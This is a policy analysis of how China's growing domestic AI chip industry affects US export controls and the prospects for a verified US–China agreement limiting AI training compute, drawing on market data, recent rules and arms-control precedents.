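# How Chinese-made AI chips change the prospects for international limits on AI computing power

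## Why AI governance came to rest on chips, and what China is building

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that developers use to train and run their models. Compute can be counted in arithmetic operations, chips or a common chip-equivalent. The approach took hold after October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Within two years, both Washington and the European Union had written compute figures into their first rules for the largest models. Proposals for international agreements on AI, several of them modelled on nuclear arms control, also rely on compute. Compute governance developed while nearly every advanced AI chip came from a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries. China is now building its own supply of AI chips, memory and software, which those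 firms and their governments do not control.

### What makes computing power a handle

Regulators have few practical ways to control AI. Training data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the case for regulating them on three properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

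How easily AI training can be detected depends on its size and electricity use. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, which would not stand out on an industrial estate. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at up to 700 watts each, draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A load of that size appears on the grid operator's meters, and its waste heat appears in infrared images. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring based on it would produce false alarms.

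A government can exclude a buyer from compute by blocking chip exports, because the buyer cannot download a replacement. This works only while the buyer has no other supplier, so exclusion depends on who owns the chip factories in a way that detecting and counting chips do not.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in under twelve days at full rated speed, or in about five weeks at a third of that speed, which is nearer to what developers get in practice.

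Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's rated processing power as a multiple of the H100's. A million chips with half the H100's rating count as 500,000 H100e. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, which strongly affect how much of the rated processing power a developer can use.

### From design to data centre

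Nvidia, in California, has designed the dominant AI chips. A logic factory prints the processor onto silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan has made the best ones, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have supplied nearly all of it. A packaging plant, again usually TSMC's, joins processor and memory into one unit. Server builders mount these units on boards and wire them together, and data centre operators link thousands of servers into a cluster.

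A chokepoint is a step that so few firms control that their governments can deny it to others. The foreign chokepoints were in the first half of this chain: chip design and the American software for it, EUV machines, advanced logic, HBM and packaging. The later steps gave foreign governments little leverage, because Chinese companies build servers well and any country with money and electricity can build a data centre. Washington could also apply its controls to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, because they run on American tools and software.

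The United States used this position against China in October 2022 and October 2023, when it restricted both the chips and the equipment for making them. The policy researcher Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, saw the restrictions as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. The controls are somewhat weaker than that comparison suggests, because the nuclear regime has inspectors, while chip exporters have had no dependable way to learn where their products went after the sale.

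### Thresholds, and who does the counting

A training-compute threshold is a number of operations above which a model, or its developer, comes under a rule. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. European regulators presume that a general-purpose model above that line has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing clusters that had fast internal networking and could exceed 10^20 operations per second, or roughly a hundred thousand H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

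Fixed compute thresholds quickly become outdated. According to figures Ansari cites, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so raising the EU threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues have recommended, would offset less than two years of growth. The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

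A deeper weakness is that both thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves. Neither Brussels nor Washington built a technical way to check that a reported total is right or that a company has reported every run. A developer can also stay under a threshold by splitting the work among several providers, or by distillation, which uses less computing power by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This may be tolerable within one jurisdiction, where the regulator can demand records and fine a company that lies. Washington and Beijing cannot do that to each other, so a limit that binds both has to rely on the physical chips.

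### The Chinese stack in late 2026

China is responding to those chokepoints with indigenization, the replacement of foreign AI chips, memory, tools and software with its own. Huawei, better known for telecommunications equipment, designs the Ascend family of AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Cambricon is a specialist designer whose customers include the big internet companies, some of which have their own chip arms, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. SMIC, the country's leading maker of advanced logic chips, and Hua Hong do most of the manufacturing, according to *China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year* (Zafar, 2026). CXMT is China's leading memory maker.

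SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and CXMT's reached $17.8 billion, about seven times the figure a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Part of CXMT's growth comes from a memory shortage that has raised prices since 2025, so its revenue is poor evidence of how much HBM it can make. Even this article lists the old foreign chokepoints of HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity as the constraints on Chinese output.

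Chinese AI chips are nevertheless in large-scale use. In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon switched on a cluster of 100,000 AI cards with Chinese-designed chips, storage and networking. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, says it trained its Kimi K3 model entirely on domestic chips. That same week, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) still gave Nvidia the lead at the top end.

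Estimates of Chinese chips' share of their home market vary. The most solid comes from the market-research firm IDC, because it covers past shipments, from January to June 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures. Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and the chip designer Hygon 3%.

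Those five Chinese suppliers add up to 47%. Smaller Chinese firms and foreign ones such as AMD share the remaining 19%, so the Chinese total is at most 66% on IDC's count. The "over 60%" in the headline of 中金在线's *AI芯片行业：国产化率升至逾60%推理成需求主引擎* (2026), a November article on a Chinese finance portal, is close to that maximum.

凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34% in this count, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which are more advanced than anything Washington licenses for China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said in May that the company's share in China was "zero". Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* adds that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese clients in that half-year, although some arrive unofficially. Unofficial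 imports could explain the difference, but 678,000 chips would be a lot to import that way.

Forecasts for all of 2026 vary even more. Two come from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, whose June numbers appear in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Goldman Sachs's forecast appears in *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

| Estimator | Market | Forecast for 2026 | Reported by |
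|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, July | Chip shipments | Chinese chips pass 50% | DIGITIMES |
| TrendForce, June | AI servers | Chinese suppliers 56%, internet firms' own chips 23%, foreign 21% | Deng |
| TrendForce, August | AI chips | Chinese chips reach 90% | Tom's Hardware |
| Bernstein, earlier in 2026 | AI chips | Nvidia falls to 8% | Tom's Hardware |

Analysts still disagree about Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025. Bernstein put it at 40%, while TrendForce data reproduced by Tom's Hardware put it at 55%, or 2.2 million of 4 million chips. Some of the difference probably comes from whether each firm counts chips or servers, measures units or money, and includes unofficial sales. Every series shows a shift toward Chinese suppliers. But if outsiders cannot settle how many Nvidia chips entered China in 2025, they would struggle to audit a Chinese statement of how many domestic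 chips exist.

Market share is also a poor guide to quantity. By IDC's figures, Nvidia's half-year shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips while Huawei's rose by fewer than 275,000, so Huawei replaced only about half of the lost shipments. TrendForce expects Chinese firms to ship five million high-end AI chips over the full year, but that forecast needs testing. Zhang cites an estimate from Dadao Times Think Tank that the United States accounted for about 94% of global AI chip supply in the first half of 2026 and China for 6%, while China made up 20% to 30% of global demand.

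### Where the two governments stand

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The Beijing summit of 13–15 May was the first visit to China by a US president in nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). It continued a truce in which each side eased restrictions on goods the other needed. Washington eased some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and Beijing suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

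AI moved up the agenda when Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The two countries set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish what either side would have to tell the other. The summit left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

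Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An agreed ceiling on compute with foreign inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that position.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced a narrower result, that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

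In the same interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent discussed chips only as goods to sell or withhold. He said the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence, and that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it as Chinese firms built their own. He judged them "probably many years behind". Earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened access again, this time including overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

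The announced results of the three meetings include no limit on compute, and the next meeting seems unlikely to produce one. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce await discussion there. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had cut back the G20's own agenda by July. The United States has also asked the group to leave AI ungoverned.

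So far, the only limits on compute between the United States and China are those Washington imposes as a supplier, and each Chinese-made chip that Huawei ships weakens them. Ansari thinks hardware controls are practicable only because chipmaking is concentrated, and expects that concentration to end. On the other hand, arms control between Washington and Moscow covered missiles that each side built for itself, and neither could have capped the other's by refusing to sell. Does a Chinese stack make compute a weaker or a stronger basis for limits that both states accept and let each other check?

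## The case for keeping control with the chip-supplying states

Defenders of the American export controls mostly think it is too early to ask that question. They argue that China's own chips are too few and too weak to have changed much, and that the gap is growing. If Washington traded the controls for an agreement, they say, it would give up leverage that still works.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published that year. Nvidia's best chip then had about five times the processing power of Huawei's, and under those plans the ratio would reach seventeen by late 2027. Huawei's new chips for 2026, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, are rated lower than their predecessor, the 910C. McGuire suspects that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume. Export controls keep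 the newest chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC is still at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

Making more chips would not close the gap either. McGuire estimated that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimate, its output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026, which fits his middle scenario of one million for the year better than his high scenario of two million.

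In his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith called compute China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race". Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, treats Chinese behaviour as evidence that the controls work. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek publicly complain about chip shortages, Beijing protests against the rules, and brokers go to great trouble to smuggle chips in. This behaviour shows that the controls impose a burden, but it is weaker evidence of how long they will do so, since buyers might complain just as loudly in the last year before they could do without foreign chips.

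Both men are arguing against looser controls rather than against a treaty on compute, but their reasoning also applies to one. Chips sold to China in return for restraint would add to its compute at once. McGuire calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could otherwise make before 2028 or 2029. China's restraint would be a promise that nobody can yet check. And if the gap really does widen every year, Washington loses little by waiting and can ask for more later. Someone who expected the gap to narrow could accept the rest of the argument and still want to bargain now.

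### How supplier control works

The controls start with a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which the Commerce Department calculates by multiplying the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, as have some slower chips that pack their processing power into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits, with less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. But the H20's fast memory, which TPP does not measure, still made it useful for running finished models at scale.

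Washington's power over factories in Taiwan and South Korea comes from the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that relies on American equipment.

The rule works only if the manufacturer knows who its customer is. According to McGuire, TSMC breached the controls in 2023 and 2024 by making Huawei nearly three million Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into a processor. Since January 2025 the Commerce Department has therefore presumed that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

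Controls on chipmaking machines act more slowly because they limit what China can make in later years, but Feith thinks they may matter most. He cites EUV lithography as the clearest success. The Netherlands, in coordination with Washington, has kept it from China since 2019. Export controls on high-bandwidth memory began in December 2024 and had quicker results. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it did not have enough high-bandwidth memory.

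The United States needs allies to maintain these controls, since ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese. The Dutch government criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own the same year, and has tightened them several times since. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China tools, components and servicing that American firms are barred from selling.

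### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can use chips that never enter China. Until November, American rules let them rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. According to Feith, their foreign subsidiaries could apparently also buy the chips, including Blackwells, the generation after the H200. He traces that gap to May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's worldwide licensing scheme, without replacing it. In late May 2026 the Commerce Department stated that such purchases needed a licence.

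The department filed a broader rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

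The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Chip factories have fewer ways to overcome the presumption against a customer from a restricted country. The AI Diffusion Rule has been formally rescinded.

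Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At full rated speed, that many chips would need five months for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, and at a third of that speed more than a year. The rule's threshold is therefore well below what a developer needs to train a leading model. It applies across data centres that are networked to work as one, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a large customer among its own buildings. A Chinese company that rented a few hundred chips from each of twenty unconnected providers would seem to stay under the threshold, though that arrangement would suit running models better than training them.

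The rule's strictness will depend on licensing decisions. Officials review applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also speaks for the administration in its talks with Beijing, so licensing could loosen or tighten depending on how those talks go.

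### Congress and the allies

Several members of Congress want to take that discretion away. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 alongside Representative Michael Baumgartner's House version. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) describes the target as "chokepoint" tools that adversaries "cannot build themselves". By that wording, the case for controlling a tool ends once China can make it.

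The bill would ban sales of deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. DUV is the generation before EUV, and SMIC uses it to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times. The bill would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to their toolmakers. The restrictions could also cover spare parts and maintenance for machines already in China, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). A servicing ban would affect factories that are already running, while a sales ban affects only future ones.

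The MATCH Act was not law by 5 December. In late November, Congress was negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defence policy bill (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Bloomberg reported that his was the last approval three export-control bills needed (cited in Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The main one, Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

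The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). The prime minister then announced his own appeal (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales this year.

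### CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The United States has argued with its allies over export controls before. From 1949 it led the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted exports of Western technology to the Soviet bloc and later to China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

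| | CoCom, 1949–1994 | Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | AI chip controls, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | 17 states by the end: NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | 48 governments, including Russia and China | The United States, with partial Dutch and Japanese controls |
| What binds them | Informal agreement by consensus; each state's own law | Published guidelines with no legal force; each state's own law | American law, extended to foreign factories |
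| What a buyer can do to qualify | Little, for the best technology | Accept international inspection | Little, for the best chips |
| When the target makes the item | Members relax that control and guard newer items | Suppliers lose their hold, but any inspections the state has accepted continue | No agreed answer |

CoCom's members disagreed about how far American law could reach. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding European companies to deliver equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan withdrew the ban in November. The MATCH Act would make a similar attempt with more leverage, because ASML depends on light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. CoCom's enforcement was also uneven. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines for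 making quieter submarine propellers, and the American government took years to find out.

CoCom responded to Soviet progress by lifting controls on older computers as they became easy to get and keeping controls on newer ones. Washington did much the same when it approved exports of the H200 chip but not Blackwell chips. This approach preserves a lead as long as the suppliers keep improving faster than the target country does.

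The nuclear regime also faced countries that learned to make what it controlled. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil followed in 1987, both with plants built outside international inspection. Suppliers could no longer stop either programme by refusing to sell. In 1991 the two rivals, by then both under civilian governments, set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear material. Reciprocal limits in this case came after supplier control had failed, though Argentina and Brazil were on far better terms than Washington and Beijing are, and neither had built a bomb.

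### Did the controls create the Chinese chip industry?

ASML says that a forced cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking. Brookings' *Ball game's over*, a June 2026 commentary, applies that objection to the whole policy. Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and by September 2023 the company was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

On this account, Beijing also concluded from the H20 that Washington could withdraw any American chip once Chinese developers had come to rely on it. Nvidia legally sold hundreds of thousands of H20s to Chinese companies until Washington banned the sales in April 2025. When Washington relented in July, the Chinese authorities told companies not to buy them. They have treated the H200 the same way, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold one to a Chinese company under the new policy.

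Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls on them. China's drive for self-reliance in chips also began before the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before Washington blacklisted the company. An example in the Brookings commentary also supports Feith. For years China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments so that its own network, UnionPay, could grow, and no American embargo prompted that.

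Both accounts predict that a Chinese chip programme would exist, so the programme's age cannot show which is right. They differ on what private customers would have done without the controls. If the controls drove demand, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent should have bought few Chinese chips before October 2022 and ordered many more after each new restriction. If Beijing's policy drove demand, their orders should follow Chinese directives, whatever Washington did. Company purchase records would show which pattern occurred. Huawei's total shipments nearly doubled in the year to June 2026, when Washington was easing restrictions on chip sales and Beijing was refusing the chips. That suggests Beijing's policy was the immediate cause, but the refusals may themselves be a response to the H20 ban.

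Another test would compare China's progress in high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricts, with its progress in ordinary memory chips, which the United States mostly does not. If export controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, progress in high-bandwidth memory should have accelerated more. The comparison is imperfect because the United States tends to control the products that are hardest to make, and China spends the most on those same products.

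China's state spending gives some support to each side. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first round came before the American restrictions on Huawei, and the two larger rounds came after them. Feith is probably right about where the programme came from, and Brookings is probably right about why Chinese companies now have to buy its products.

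Neither side expects new sales of American chips to bring back China's old dependence on them. Brookings considers the Chinese market lost, and Feith thinks sales would "subsidize" China's own industry. Whether export controls push China to make its own technology therefore matters less for AI chips, where Beijing has already decided to do so, than for DUV machines, which Chinese factories still buy from abroad in large numbers. Cutting off those machines would reduce what China can make for some years, but it would also give every Chinese factory a reason to buy Chinese tools.

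### What supplier control leaves out

Denying China chips and chipmaking machines does not reveal what its factories make. For 2025 the Commerce Department put Chinese output at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from that company alone. Outsiders could not tell how many of these contained dies left over from TSMC. Estimates of smuggling vary even more. Feith cites a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of all the compute in China. Nvidia designed those chips and foreign factories made them, under rules intended to keep track of them. A licensed sale at least creates a record of the buyer, so Washington has fewer records when policy moves Chinese demand to Huawei.

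The controls also place no limit on the states that impose them. McGuire describes their goal as maximising the American advantage in AI. Under the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence before it can rent the equivalent of 800 H100s to a Chinese company. An American company could rent a hundred thousand in the same building, and the chips' exporter would only have to file reports. The recognised nuclear powers at least undertook to negotiate towards disarmament under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the chip controls contain no equivalent undertaking. Even if the controls worked perfectly, they would not limit the largest training runs, which take place in the United States.

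## The case for a bilateral agreement that trades chip access for verified limits

Export controls let Washington order Nvidia not to sell chips to Alibaba, but Washington cannot give the same order to Huawei, which designs its own processors and has SMIC make them. Supporters of a bilateral agreement therefore argue that as Chinese factories supply more of China's compute, only limits that Beijing accepts will cover that compute, and that Beijing will want something in return. That could be the same limit on American developers, goods that China cannot yet make well, or both.

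Supporters of such an agreement model it on late Cold War arms control, in which each side accepted limits on its own missiles to secure limits on the other's. The fullest attempt to apply this model to AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The paper takes many of its clauses from the missile treaties.

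### What the missile treaties did

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Each side declared its missiles and where it kept them, then let the other's inspectors check the declaration. For thirteen years inspectors could also watch the gates of designated missile factories. They weighed the larger vehicles coming out and X-rayed some of them, but they could not enter the factories.

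The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged the coordinates of their sites, shared flight data from missile tests and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

Declarations make cheating easier to prove. An inspector who finds one missile at an undeclared site has found a breach, without having to estimate how many others exist. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips would also be a breach, whatever the chips were computing. But satellites could photograph missile silos, and missiles had no commercial use, whereas AI chips are small and do mostly commercial work. The INF Treaty also stayed in force after its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing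 a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

Neither treaty had one side sell the other anything. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer precedent for trading chips for limits. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The United States and Europe lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed those steps. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 under a clause that prevented any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing their return. Chip sales would be harder to reverse than sanctions relief, because a government can reimpose sanctions in a day but can't easily recover a chip or chipmaking machine it has already sold.

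### The MIRI draft

MIRI's researchers fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, and they wrote their treaty to stop anyone from building it. The treaty's limits are therefore much stricter than a deal about commercial or military rivalry would need.

No member could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

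Every cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Working at low precision and half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so smaller groups of chips could stay outside the system. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training new models. They would also track new chips from the memory and processor factories to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

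Without further rules, a fixed ceiling on training compute would allow more capable models over time. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers each year need about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9×10^24 today. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. That ban would be much harder to verify than the number of chips, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

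An Executive Council would run the treaty. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and each would have a veto. A technical body would keep the registers, organise inspections and pass everything it learned to both governments, whose intelligence agencies would continue to do their own checks.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. American companies would stop training larger models, and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the medium-sized training runs that remained. China would accept the same rules while behind in AI, and would open to inspection the chip factories whose output Washington now has to guess. In return, Beijing would regain access to foreign chips. Sales of AI chips between members would have a "presumption of approval", while sales to countries outside the treaty would have a presumption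 of denial.

Sales of chipmaking machines would have no presumption of approval, even between treaty members. Both council members would have to consent to each sale after weighing the risk that the buyer might later leave the treaty. The proposal requires this because AI chips last only a few years, while a country that joined, built up its factories and then left could go on making chips for much longer.

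Some proposals do not require a treaty. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored in 2024 whether Washington could exempt chips from its export controls if the chips had built-in limits on their use. In a MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most technical methods of checking compute still needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace them. Inspectors can already count chips in a data centre and install cameras if the government lets them in. Washington would ease its export controls in return for that access.

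### Which relief comes first

McGuire objects to this trade because chips add to China's compute at once while its restraint remains a promise. That objection applies most strongly to a deal in which Washington makes its concessions first. Scher and colleagues describe stages that lead from joint declarations to a full treaty, but they do not say when export controls would ease. Their argument about tools suggests that Washington should start with the concessions it can most easily take back. The schedule below is one way to apply that principle. The United States would make the same declarations as China and admit Chinese inspectors at every step.

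| Step | What China does, under inspection | What Washington relieves | What Washington can take back after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its large data centres and opens a sample of them | Renting of advanced chips in third countries | Almost everything, since the provider can cut off access |
| 2 | Registers every chip in those centres and accepts permanent monitoring | Finished chips, in quarterly lots | Later lots; chips already delivered age within years |
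| 3 | Admits inspectors to its memory, processor and packaging plants | High-bandwidth memory | Later shipments; memory already built into chips stays |
| 4 | Keeps to an agreed limit for several years | Chipmaking machines, if any | Spare parts and servicing |

Memory comes after finished chips because it would go into Chinese processors that no outsider has counted. It could also add more compute than its price suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei could make enough dies in 2025 for up to 750,000 chips, at two dies each, but had memory for no more than 300,000.

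The order matters because Washington would have nothing left to withhold if it delivered all the chips at the start. McGuire considered a quantity of three million Nvidia H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated processing power, so three million of them amount to about three million H100e. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts Huawei's whole output for 2026 at 0.88 million H100e. At that rate, Huawei would need nearly three and a half years to match the three million H200s.

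Suppose Nvidia delivered the three million chips over three years, in twelve lots of 250,000. Each lot would equal a little over three months of Huawei's output. If inspectors discovered a breach at the end of the first year, Nvidia would have delivered one million chips, and Washington could withhold the other two million. If the delivered chips stayed useful for four years, all of them would be obsolete within four years of the breach.

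Chipmaking tools, unlike chips, would keep adding to China's computing power after they were sold. Tools that let Chinese factories make an extra 0.88 million H100e a year would match the three million H200s in about three and a half years, and lithography machines can run for decades. A ban on servicing the machines would slow them down, but it would also give Chinese engineers a strong reason to learn to maintain them.

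Even if made in stages, chip deliveries would increase what China could do if it left the agreement. Feith's median estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about two million H100e at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output would bring that to nearly three million, and three million H200s would roughly double that total. If China then broke the agreement, it could finish any given training run in about half the time, provided it could link all the chips together.

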